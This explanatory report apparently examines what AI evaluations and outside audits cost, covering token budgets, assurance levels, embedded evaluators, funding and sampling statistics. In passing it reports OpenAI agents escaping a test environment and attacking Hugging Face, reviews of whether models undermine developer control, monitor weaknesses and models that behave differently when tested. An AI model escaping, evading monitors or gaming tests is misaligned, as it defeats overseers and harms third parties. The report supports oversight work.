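Sharing results would save money without removing any tasks. The coalition points out that developers, universities and auditors often pay for nearly the same runs, then publish one score and keep the detailed records private. If every expensive run served two groups, each would pay half. An auditor who wants to confirm a developer's score still has a reason to pay for new runs, because reusing the developer's records means trusting that they are accurate.

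### What a small compute budget misses

Testers normally limit how many tokens an agent may use before they count the attempt as a failure. Lowering the limit is an easy way to save money, but it can make a capable model look harmless. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured this effect in 2026.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes hacking tests in which AI agents had to break into systems and find a hidden piece of text. AISI reported the results as a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80 percent of the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. The best models had a horizon of roughly two hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, and about 14 hours with a limit of 50 million. If a regulator required extra safeguards for any model with a horizon above eight hours (an invented rule), the cheaper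 test would put these models below the threshold, even though they exceed it with 50 million tokens.

A low token limit affects the longest tasks most, because agents need more tokens for tasks that would take a person longer. AISI roughly estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for a one-hour task and billions for a week's work. In about 8 percent of its hacking tasks, no attempt succeeded with fewer than 10 million tokens. No model completed a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours with fewer than 30 million.

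AISI's suite has 71 such tasks, with five attempts at each. With these budgets and the Opus 4.7 prices used earlier, the reading alone could cost up to $8,900 if all of it came from the cache, and up to $89,000 at full price. With the 2.5-million limit, those maximums would be $440 and $4,400. Actual costs would be lower, since an agent stops when it succeeds.

Larger token budgets raise scores much more on some tests than on others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical results behind AISI's account. Raising the limit from its usual level to between 5 and 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on difficult maths problems and on a set of expert-level academic questions, though the maths result rests on only 12 problems. On a medical test, the gain was 0.3 points. Two software tests gained only 0.3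 and 1.3 points beyond the top of their usual range, which already allows many millions of tokens. AISI's shorter account mentions a gain of about 25 percent on software tasks, but that compares 10 million tokens with one million, and some public tests already allow more than one million.

The protocol may also raise the scores. Agents could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In all the hacking tests and half the runs of the main experiment, the software told them whether each answer was correct. Such feedback seems realistic for hacking, because a hacker finds out whether a break-in has worked. It is less clearly realistic for academic questions, where nobody would normally confirm a correct answer.

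Many short attempts can't always replace a long one. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten short ones that used the same total number of tokens, and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. The short attempts solved 61 percent of the academic questions, compared with 42 percent for the long one. On the maths problems, the two approaches performed about the same on average, but three of the newest models did worse with the short attempts. An evaluator who wants both a high token limit and a reliable average therefore has to pay for several long attempts.

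Checking whether the token limit was high enough costs almost nothing extra, because one long run also records what the agent had achieved at every smaller budget. If the score was still rising near the end, the final score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. On AISI's hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, so even this expensive test didn't show the most they could do. AISI is now trying to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones, which could save more than shortening the tests if it works.

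### Falling prices and rising costs

Evaluation is getting cheaper if the tester holds the required performance fixed, but not necessarily otherwise. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (Cottier, 2025), a talk by a researcher who also studied these prices for the research group Epoch AI, reports that the price of reaching a given score on a test falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. Cottier was unsure whether such rapid falls would continue. Even at the 9-fold rate, a level of performance that costs $40,000 to test today would cost about $4,400 in a year and $500 in two.

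Cottier expected thorough testing of the newest models to cost perhaps millions of dollars a year, because they keep improving as people spend more on running them. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach and colleagues, November 2025) similarly found that a fixed level of capability gets much cheaper over time, while the best available performance requires more and more spending.

AISI's figures give a rough idea of how fast the cost of frontier tests might rise. With the 2.5-million-token limit, the time horizon in hacking doubled every 4.7 months, and with the higher limit it grew faster. Even at the slower rate, tasks at the edge of models' ability would be almost six times as long after a year. AISI found that token use grows with task length raised to a power between 0.7 and 1, so tests that stay at that edge would need about 3.5 to 6 times as many tokens each year.

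Lower token prices offset some of this. Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens in September 2025, and Opus 4.7 cost $5 in May 2026. McFadyen and colleagues also found that, in four of six benchmarks, newer models used fewer tokens on tasks they could solve. These savings could slow the rise considerably, but prices would have to fall threefold every year to cancel most of even the low estimate of that rise.

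The falling price applies to checks that need a fixed level of skill. A classifier that looks for requests for weapon recipes doesn't have to become more capable each time the model does, unless users find better ways to disguise the requests. Rerunning last year's tests after a small update also takes a fixed level of skill, as does checking whether a small open model has caught up with last year's best. Some monitors of agents, though, will have to improve along with the attacks, since Pramod and colleagues' smallest monitor was much worse than the larger ones at catching prompt injections.

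The cost is rising for tests that measure the most a new model can do. Waiting for the price to fall would defeat the purpose of these tests because, as Cottier argues, a capability that is expensive when it first appears soon becomes cheap enough for many people to use. An attack that costs $250 in tokens today would cost about $28 after a year if prices fell at the slowest rate in the range, and testers who had skipped the $250 run would have had no warning.

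Human baselines become more expensive as models become able to do longer tasks, because the people they are compared with have to work longer too. Cheaper tokens don't reduce this cost. At $100 an hour, one person's attempt at a two-hour task costs $200, and an attempt at a 14-hour task costs $1,400. A week-long task would cost about $4,000 per attempt, excluding the cost of tokens.

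## What does an outside audit of a developer cost, and who pays for it?

An outside audit of a frontier developer (a company whose models are among the most capable) probably costs between $300,000 and several million dollars. Brundage and colleagues, who give this range, call it a loose estimate with very high uncertainty. Most of the money pays for skilled labour, so the price depends mainly on how many auditors there are, how long they stay and how much they are allowed to see.

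### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels. At each higher level, auditors see more of the company and rely less on what it tells them.

| Level | Access | Auditors | Time | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents; interviews with key staff | One organisation or a small team | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 per audit |
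| 2, moderate | Part of the inner workings of the main systems; samples of training and testing logs; decision records; interviews across departments | One or more accredited organisations, with specialist subcontractors | Months at least | $1 million or more per audit |
| 3, high | The full inner workings of all models; training data; authority to examine any system or decision | Several accredited auditors, with many subcontractors | Several years | Several million dollars a year |
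| 4, very high | As level 3, plus logs that reveal tampering, and inspections of buildings and hardware | Several independently chosen teams, probably with government involvement | Continuous | Several million dollars a year |

A level 1 audit can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, such as writing working code for a cyberattack. It can't show whether the company follows its own written rules, because the auditors mostly accept what the staff tell them. At level 2, the auditors check a sample of the staff's claims themselves, so they can catch carelessness or a company that reports only its favourable test results. They still assume that nobody is deliberately deceiving them and that the parts they didn't examine resemble the parts they did.

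A Level 3 audit would reveal most deliberate concealment, including undisclosed major training runs. A Level 4 audit would have to work even if the company took every opportunity to cheat. Brundage and colleagues think governments might eventually need Level 4 to verify an AI safety agreement between the United States and China.

The estimates for levels 3 and 4 are the least reliable, because in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues considered level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible. They also give one figure for both, "several million dollars", although level 4 adds separate teams, unannounced inspections and tests that destroy samples of hardware. Three teams each doing the work of a level 3 audit would roughly triple the labour, so that figure is probably too low for level 4. The most useful figure for now is $1 million or more for level 2, the level Brundage and colleagues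 recommend as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

### An estimate from staff and time

There appears to be no public price for an audit of a frontier developer. But the team size and duration of several outside reviews in 2026 are public, which is enough for a rough estimate:

**labour cost = people × years × salary × overhead**

An old OpenAI job listing, apparently from 2023, offered $245,000 to $310,000 a year, plus shares, for a role on the team that evaluates its models. The assumed overhead, which covers benefits, management, offices and secure equipment, brings the total in the table to between 1.5 and 2 times the salaries.

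METR's *Updates* describe two three-week exercises in which outsiders looked for weaknesses in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes six METR employees working with Anthropic's internal systems. Reuters gives no end date, so the table assumes a year.

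| Outside review | Staff and time | Salaries | With overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, Anthropic's agent monitoring | 1 person, 3 weeks | $14,000–$18,000 | $21,000–$36,000 |
| METR and Redwood Research, OpenAI's agent monitoring | 2 people, 3 weeks | $28,000–$36,000 | $42,000–$72,000 |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | 6 people, 4 months | $490,000–$620,000 | $735,000–$1.24 million |
| METR at Anthropic | 6 people, 1 year (assumed) | $1.47–$1.86 million | $2.2–$3.7 million |

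These results fit the published estimates fairly well. Apollo's review would cost about as much as level 2, and a year of METR's work at Anthropic about as much as level 3. But neither review fully matches the description of its level. Apollo will examine four claims about whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the company's control over them, which is much narrower than the company's safety practices as a whole. Anthropic gives METR no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of its models. The salary figures could also be too high, since a non-profit may pay less than OpenAI does, or too low, since pay in the industry has probably risen since 2023.

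The estimate leaves out what the audited company spends. OpenAI has promised Apollo the tools and computing it needs for its tests, and Anthropic provides METR's staff with hardware and office space. The company's own employees also work on the audit. As a hypothetical example, if OpenAI assigned two people full time to help Apollo's six, the labour would rise by a third. Brundage and colleagues also want secure environments where auditors can run tests but can't take secrets away. A company would pay for most of such an environment once and reuse it in later audits.

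In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Two METR researchers and one from another non-profit investigated. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they were on site for six days, up from the two initially planned. If all three were there every day, that makes 18 working days, worth $25,000 to $43,000 at the rates above, plus any time they spent on the case elsewhere. Auditors can save labour by having AI systems read the records, but the results are less reliable.

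The investigators had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had significantly worse judgement than human researchers. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand. Brundage and colleagues expect automation to make audits cheaper over time, but they add that auditors may need to spend more on computing as the stakes rise, which could cancel the saving.

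### A comparison with financial audits

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) suggests that each leading AI company should pay 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a shared fund. With capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion per company, each would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million. The paper puts this in the same range as the average fee for a financial audit of a company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. One company's contribution would pay for 10 to 50 level 2 audits at $1 million each.

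The comparison shows that large companies can afford audit bills of this size, but not that an AI audit should cost as much. Accountants check a whole company's books against settled rules, while AI auditors have no agreed standards yet and have mostly examined a few models or claims at a time. An AI audit that covered a whole company in similar detail would need many more people than AI audit teams had in 2026.

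Capital spending is also an awkward basis for the payment. A developer that rents its computing from a cloud company may have little capital spending, even if it trains some of the largest models. Such a developer would pay very little unless the fund counted its rent as well.

### How often audits have to happen

In Illinois, SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI instead specifies when a developer needs an independent assessment, as Koivula and Tlaie note. Under the code, the developer should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code doesn't define what that means in practice.

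One level 2 audit a year could cost a developer about as much as a level 1 audit of every major release. The annual audit costs $1 million or more. If major releases come about 110 days apart, as Gomez and colleagues estimate, auditing each one would mean 3.3 level 1 audits a year, for a total of $1 million to $2 million. Outsiders learn more about the company from the annual audit, but the release audits keep their information about the models current. A developer that wanted both would pay at least $2 million to $3 million a year.

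At the federal level, the United States relies on promises from developers. In late September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) says the accord's voluntary steps include working with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess safety practices. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that it was still unsettled a few weeks later who would fund the evaluators, how much access they would get and whom they would report to. All three affect the price. A company could keep its promise with a three-week review of one system or with a permanent team of six, which by the estimates above costs roughly a hundred times as much.

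### Embedded evaluators

The most ambitious promises of 2026 concern embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to that of employees. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised this in September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly said his company would do the same. An embedded team could follow training and internal use as they happen, so it comes closer to continuous auditing than a yearly visit does. It also only has to learn the company's systems once.

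Anthropic's arrangement with METR is the more generous of the two so far. Reuters reports that six METR employees have roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and its practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may criticise those redactions in public as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

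Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and METR's is the highest. In the lowest tier, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in this tier and is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report. In the middle tier, evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

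OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that they will get some of the resources its researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. These include source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff. Besides Apollo's four-month assessment, the agreements cover:

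- METR, which will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.
- Transluce, which will spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Both sides intend a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027.
- Goodfire, which will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

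These are useful projects, but they fall short of Altman's pledge. As thezvi points out, the evaluators can't read the company's internal chat, they can speak only with certain employees, and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Mother Jones adds that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for security, intellectual property or technical reasons, and that it chooses which staff Apollo may interview. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed.

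Apollo obtained some protection for its findings. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

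Such restrictions make an audit less useful without making it much cheaper. The team costs the same whether or not it can read the internal chat, and evaluators who have to negotiate over each document spend paid hours negotiating instead of auditing. Interviews also reveal less if employees are afraid to talk. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reports that two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and that one said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account and said it was committed to embedding outside assessors.

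### Evaluators' money and staff

METR's funding has grown quickly. In October 2024, the Audacious Project, a group of donors, arranged about $38 million for METR and the research organisation RAND to test AI for dangerous capabilities in a joint project. About $17 million of this was for METR, according to its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) estimated that each of its three main lines of work could use around $5 million in 2026, or $15 million in total. In August 2026, METR announced that donors had committed around $71 million in the previous six months. AVERI, the AI auditing research institute where Brundage works, had raised $7.5 million when it launched in January.

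Placing a team as large as METR's at Anthropic in each of the six companies that signed the White House accord would cost $13 million to $22 million a year, by the estimate above. METR's new commitments would cover that for three to five years if METR spent the money on nothing else, but it also plans to study what models can do on their own, track whether AI is speeding up its own development, and investigate incidents.

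Finding 36 qualified people could be harder than finding the money. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that the organisation struggled to hire enough researchers despite its fundraising, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. METR competes for researchers with the companies it evaluates and, as a non-profit, can't offer them shares. Money may be a bigger obstacle for less well-known evaluators. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the problem is partly money, because the field still needs a viable business model.

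### Who should pay

METR currently relies on donations. Its *Featured Research* explains that it takes no payment for assessing companies, although they supply access and tokens. METR would find it hard to test their unreleased models if they withdrew that access. Donations are also unpredictable, and Koivula and Tlaie consider them insufficient for a field that has to grow.

The developer could pay instead, as companies pay their accountants. LMArena, which measures how well models perform by collecting feedback from millions of users, already sells evaluations to AI developers and other businesses. Less than four months after sales began, customers were spending at a rate of more than $30 million a year (LMArena, 2026). Those customers want accurate results because they use them to improve their models, whereas a company that buys a safety audit may prefer a favourable result to an accurate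 one.

Koivula and Tlaie give several reasons why an auditor might favor a client. The auditor may depend on that client for most of its income, or its staff may own shares in the client or hope to work there later. Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron, also earned millions from it in consulting fees and ignored signs of fraud. Brundage and colleagues would require level 2 auditors to have several sources of income, disclose their terms and observe a waiting period when people move between auditor and developer. From level 3 upwards, someone other than the audited company would have to pay.

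Conflicts of interest can arise even without an audit fee. OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before choosing it as an evaluator, according to a press report that thezvi cites. Goodfire reportedly declined. Experts told Reuters they were concerned about the evaluators' independence because OpenAI and Anthropic choose their own evaluators.

A pooled fund would address both problems because it would both choose and pay the auditors. In Koivula and Tlaie's plan, an independent non-profit would run the fund and replace a company's auditors after a set period. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would bring in the first members and provide the initial money. But contributions would be voluntary, so a company that disliked the findings could stop paying, and the fund's managers would know this. A mandatory levy would remove that threat, but it would require legislation.

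Governments can also pay for audits from taxes. The UK does this through AISI, which also helps fund METR. Public money makes auditors independent of the developers, but it ties them to the government's budget and priorities. Brundage and colleagues prefer not to rely on governments alone, because governments may lack the expertise and speed that auditing needs.

Insurers have a financial reason to want accurate audits, because they pay when something goes wrong. Koivula and Tlaie cite the example of Germany, where a boiler explosion in 1865 led a group of businessmen to found an association that inspected and insured steam boilers. The association grew into the inspection organisations now known as TÜV. An AI insurer could similarly charge less to developers that pass an audit. If the discount were 10 percent (an invented figure), a $1 million audit would pay for itself once the annual premium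 exceeded $10 million.

However, boilers explode one at a time, and often enough for insurers to learn how much an inspection is worth. A failure in a widely used AI model could harm many customers at once, and insurers have little experience to base a price on. They also have no reason to reward developers for preventing harm that the insurers wouldn't have to cover. Koivula and Tlaie therefore think this arrangement needs laws that make developers clearly liable for the harm their systems cause.

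### Would competing auditors go easy on their clients?

Some proposals would let private auditors compete for developers' business under government supervision. Fathom, an AI governance non-profit, wants the government to set safety standards based on outcomes and to license "independent verification organisations" to certify that developers meet them. Developers that chose to take part would receive partial protection from lawsuits. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic have proposed a similar system.

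Scholl argues in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that verifiers would compete on speed and cost. Suppose a thorough verifier charges $1 million and takes four months, while a rival charges $500,000 and takes one month (invented figures). Both certificates give the developer the same legal protection, so it has good reason to choose the rival. The thorough verifier then has to cut its work to the legal minimum or lose its clients.

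Scholl's main example is the credit rating agencies before the financial crisis of 2008. Banks paid them to rate packages of loans and could go to a more compliant agency if one refused to give the top rating. The agencies had government certification, as the verifiers would. Penalties came about a decade later and were too small to threaten the agencies, while an agency that refused the business would have lost market share immediately. Customers may not push for strict audits, because they would bear only part of the damage from a serious AI failure.

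Supporters of licensed verifiers reply that the government would still set the standard, so verifiers would compete only over how to meet it. A verifier whose clients failed to meet the standard could lose its licence and all its income. They also argue that competition would reward better ways of measuring safety, which the field badly needs. In Hadfield and Clark's version, the verifier could penalise a developer, so it wouldn't have to choose between approving the company and losing a client. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, adds that independent verifiers would keep technical findings separate from political decisions. Scholl doubts this, pointing out that vaccines became a political issue despite solid evidence that they are safe.

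The disagreement depends largely on whether the government would notice a bad audit in time. It probably would if failures were frequent and visible, and the threat of losing a licence could then deter bad audits. But the frontier AI harms that worry people most are rare and may come years after the audit, as the losses did for the credit rating agencies. A standard based on outcomes gives little warning here, because a careless verifier and a careful one have the same record until something goes wrong.

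Assigning auditors at random would stop developers from shopping around. Scholl objects that it would also remove the competition that is supposed to drive innovation. A regulator could keep some of that competition by sending more work to the verifiers whose findings hold up best, but someone would have to check the audits to identify them. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit with the power to withdraw accreditation. If it repeated one audit in ten in full, the total cost of auditing would rise by about 10 percent, or $100,000 for each $1 million audit.

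## How many checks are needed to catch a problem?

The number of checks an auditor needs depends mainly on how rare the problem is. If one transcript in 20 is faulty, an auditor will almost certainly find an example with a little over 100 checks. If one in 100,000 is faulty, the same certainty requires more than half a million checks, which is expensive in total even if each check is cheap.

### The sample-size formula

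Suppose a share *p* of transcripts is faulty, and an auditor checks randomly chosen transcripts with recall *r*. Each check finds a fault with probability *pr* and finds nothing with probability 1 − *pr*. If the checks are independent, the probability that *n* of them all find nothing is 1 − *pr* multiplied by itself *n* times. To find at least one fault with confidence *c*, the auditor has to bring that probability down to 1 − *c*. Solving for *n* gives:

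***n* = ln(1 − *c*) / ln(1 − *pr*)**

For rare faults, the number of checks needed is about 4.6/(*pr*) for 99 percent confidence and 3/(*pr*) for 95 percent, where *p* is the fault rate and *r* is the recall. A fault that is ten times as rare takes ten times as many checks, and halving the recall doubles the number.

| Share of transcripts with the fault | Checks for 99 percent confidence | Cost at 20 cents a check | Cost at $25 a check |
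|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 113 | $23 | $2,800 |
| 0.1 percent | 5,755 | $1,150 | $144,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 575,644 | $115,000 | $14.4 million |

The table assumes a recall of 80 percent, about what Pramod and colleagues' simplest monitor achieved. With perfect recall, the three sample sizes would fall to 90, 4,603 and 460,515. The lower price is roughly the cost of having Opus 4.7 read a 40,000-token transcript once, and the higher price is the cost of 15 minutes of an expert's time at a hypothetical rate of $100 an hour.

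These costs don't include reviewing false alarms. The formula assumes that somebody looks into every flag and dismisses the wrong ones. With a false positive rate of 1 percent, the largest sample would produce about 5,760 false flags. Reviewing them at $25 each would cost $144,000, more than the automated checks.

Veterinarians use the same formula to show that a herd or a country is free of a disease. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024) explains that absolute proof would require testing every animal with a perfect test. Veterinarians instead choose a "design prevalence", a low level of infection that they want to be able to detect. An AI auditor has to make the same choice because nobody knows *p* in advance. To use the formula, the auditor must decide how rare a fault has to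 be before missing it is acceptable.

An auditor who samples from a small set needs fewer checks than the formula gives, because the formula assumes an unlimited supply of cases. If 10 of a company's 200 release decisions broke its own rules, an auditor who read a random 73 of the 200 would have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one violation, assuming they recognized every violation they read. The formula gives 90. The same arithmetic works for sampling people, for instance to see whether staff understand the code that AI has written for them.

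### Samples that find nothing

If *n* checks find no faults, the "rule of three" says the auditor can be 95 percent confident that the true fault rate is below 3/*n*. The rule follows from the formula above, because ln(0.05) is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, provided they had treated more than 30 patients. If the checks have recall *r*, the limit rises to 3/(*nr*). With 80 percent recall, 3,000 clean checks give a limit of 1 in 800 instead of 1 in 1,000.

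The 95 percent means that if the true rate were at or above the limit, a clean sample would turn up at most 5 percent of the time. The probability that the rate is below the limit also depends on what the auditor had reason to believe beforehand, so it need not be 95 percent.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this reasoning to public sets of harmful prompts. AdvBench, a widely used set, has 520 prompts. If a model refuses them all, the 95 percent upper limit on its rate of harmful responses is 0.57 percent, or about one in 174. But a model that gives a harmful response once in 1,000 prompts has a 59 percent chance of passing the test, and one that does so once in 10,000 has a 95 percent chance. Keeping the chance of a false pass below 5 percent takes 299 prompts when the harm rate is 1 percent and 299,572 when it is 1 in 100,000. The largest of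 the eight sets Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. Kaur concludes that such tests are adequate for common harms but far too small for rare ones, and disagrees with critics who consider them nearly worthless.

The upper limit is a poor estimate of the failure rate itself. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates expected failures by multiplying the failure rate by the number of queries. If an auditor used the upper limit as that rate, a service with a million conversations a day would seem to have 10,000 failures a day after 300 checks without a failure, but only 1,000 after 3,000. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* gives this as a reason not to use such cautious limits in later decisions. Drug regulators require the rule of three for side effects that didn't appear in trials, but according to *Exploring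 the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, it can likewise make an unobserved side effect seem more common than it is.

An auditor who finds one fault in 299 checks has not shown that more than 1 percent of cases are faulty. A European guide to animal-disease surveillance, *Coordinated surveillance system under the One Health approach for cross‐border pathogens*, similarly points out that one positive test doesn't show that the disease is above the chosen level.

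Both the formula and the rule assume independent checks, but test writers often produce many prompts from one template. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. The usual correction divides the sample size by the "design effect":

**design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ***

Here *m* is the number of prompts in each group and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a group. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* (Stevenson, 2021) uses the same formula for cows from the same herd. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. A test with 520 prompts then provides about as much information as one with 153 independent prompts, and the upper limit rises from 0.57 percent to about 2 percent. Kaur cautions that this correction is only approximate.

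Testers also have to say whether they are counting prompts or responses. Anthropic reported in its model card for Claude 2, an older model, that the model gave a response worse than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Kaur points out that this missing figure is the one that matters to users, because they receive responses.

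Asking the same question repeatedly can reveal failures that one attempt misses. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found that estimated failure rates started near zero and levelled off only after a moderate number of repeats, and concluded that shallow testing underestimates the risk. Small random samples give the right failure rate on average, because a few large overestimates offset the many samples that show no failures. But a developer that runs one small test will most likely see no failures.

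What counts as a failure can matter as much as the number of checks. The repeated-inference study took 100 responses to each of 90 prompts and found that 6.1 percent of responses from GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open model, were gibberish. Gemma produced almost no gibberish but failed to refuse in about 14 percent of its responses. An auditor of GPT-OSS needs only a few dozen checks to find a failure if gibberish counts as one, but could need many more if only harmful answers count.

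### A common tendency and a single catastrophic act

Checking a sample can reveal a problem that recurs often, but it can't stop a single catastrophic act outside the sample.

Suppose a service has a million conversations a day, and its developer checks a random 1 percent of them with a method that catches 80 percent of the faulty conversations it checks. If one conversation in 1,000 is faulty, the 10,000 checks will find about eight faulty conversations a day, and the chance of finding none is about 1 in 3,000. If one conversation that day contains working instructions for a weapon, the chance of finding it is 0.8 percent.

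Checking every conversation raises the chance of catching that one act to 80 percent, the recall of the check. To raise it further, the developer needs a better check or several checks that miss different problems. Three checks that each catch 80 percent would together catch 99.2 percent if their misses were independent, which is hard to achieve.

Tests before release face the same problem on a larger scale. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that evaluations use hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in use process billions a day. To forecast rare failures from small samples, they measured the probability that the model would give a harmful answer to each query, even if it nearly always refused. They then fitted a line to the ten highest probabilities, on a transformed scale, and extended it to predict the highest probability in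 a much larger set of queries.

The researchers used 900 queries to forecast the risk of misuse among 90,000, and their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86 percent of the time. They reduced the computation needed by calculating the probability of one particular harmful answer directly, which takes a single pass through the model instead of thousands of sampled responses. But the method underestimated the risk in 34 percent of their tests of the riskiest query. It also assumes that later queries resemble the test queries and that attackers don't adapt, and the researchers tested it only on Claude models from 2024. Such a forecast could help a developer decide which behaviour to check for in every conversation, but it wouldn't catch the behaviour when it occurred.

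Finding rare behaviour by sampling alone takes an enormous number of responses. To collect reliable examples of behaviour such as swearing or switching into Chinese, *PosteriorBench* (2026) sampled 50 million responses to each of 20 prompts, a billion in total. It used a tiny model with 0.8 billion parameters and checked the responses with simple text searches. Generating a billion responses at Opus 4.7's list price would cost $5 million if each were 200 tokens long. The paper uses the collection to compare cheaper methods, such as training the model on its own unwanted responses so that it produces more of them.

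A clean result limits the failure rate only for inputs like those in the test, so even a very large test can miss a problem if it uses the wrong inputs. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with about 9,000 real user queries and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. This difference may matter less for deliberate attacks, since the real queries came from ordinary use. A clean result would also be less informative if the model recognised the test and behaved differently, however many prompts the testers used.

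### Frequent audits or thorough ones

Audits of a company or a system raise a related problem, because a fixed yearly budget can pay for a few thorough audits or many shallow ones. Suppose an auditor comes every *T* years. A fault appears at a random moment and stays until the auditor finds it, and each audit catches it with probability *r*, whatever earlier audits missed. On average, the first audit comes *T*/2 after the fault appears. It takes 1/*r* audits on average to find the fault, so the auditor has to wait another 1/*r* − 1 intervals after the first visit. The expected delay is:

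***T*/2 + *T*(1/*r* − 1) = *T*(1/*r* − 1/2)**

With $1 million a year, a developer could buy one audit with a recall of 0.9, and the expected delay in finding a fault would be about 223 days. The same money could buy ten $100,000 audits with a recall of only 0.3 each, and the expected delay would fall to about 103 days. The delay is shorter because a fault missed by one audit can be caught by the next, about five weeks later.

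The result reverses if the shallow audits cannot detect that kind of fault, for example because they cover only the public model and the fault is in an internal one. They would then never find it, however often they were repeated, while a thorough audit that can detect it would still have an expected delay of 223 days.

An average recall of 0.3 could mean that each audit has an independent 30 percent chance of finding each fault, in which case ten audits would find about 97 percent of the faults present from the start. It could also mean that every audit finds the same 30 percent, in which case ten audits are no better than one. A developer could investigate which applies by planting the same known faults before several audits and checking whether the auditors keep missing the same ones.

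Suppose that faults invisible to shallow audits come to light in some other way after two years. The thorough audit then gives the shorter average delay if at least about 19 percent of faults are of this kind. This average treats all faults as equally harmful. If the invisible ones are worse, for example because somebody is hiding them, the thorough audit becomes worthwhile at a lower percentage.

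Kaur makes a similar case for skilled testing of models. Suppose a team of attackers would succeed 90 percent of the time against a dangerous model and 10 percent of the time against an acceptable one. If the team fails, that is as strong a sign that the model is acceptable as about 4,400 prompts with no harmful response, in a test designed to distinguish a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 from half that rate. But if the attackers would also succeed against 85 percent of acceptable models, their failure is much weaker evidence. Kaur's percentages are illustrative, and measuring the 90 percent figure requires a model already known to be dangerous. An attack counts as one trial even if the team tries a hundred prompts, because each attempt builds on the last.

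### Stratified and risk-based sampling

A simple random sample gives every case the same chance of selection, so it may contain very few cases of a rare kind. If 1 percent of a service's conversations involve agents, a random sample of 1,000 conversations will include only about ten. Stratified sampling avoids this by dividing the cases into groups, or strata, and sampling each group separately. According to Stevenson, it gives a more precise estimate of the overall rate when cases within a group are similar and the groups differ from one another.

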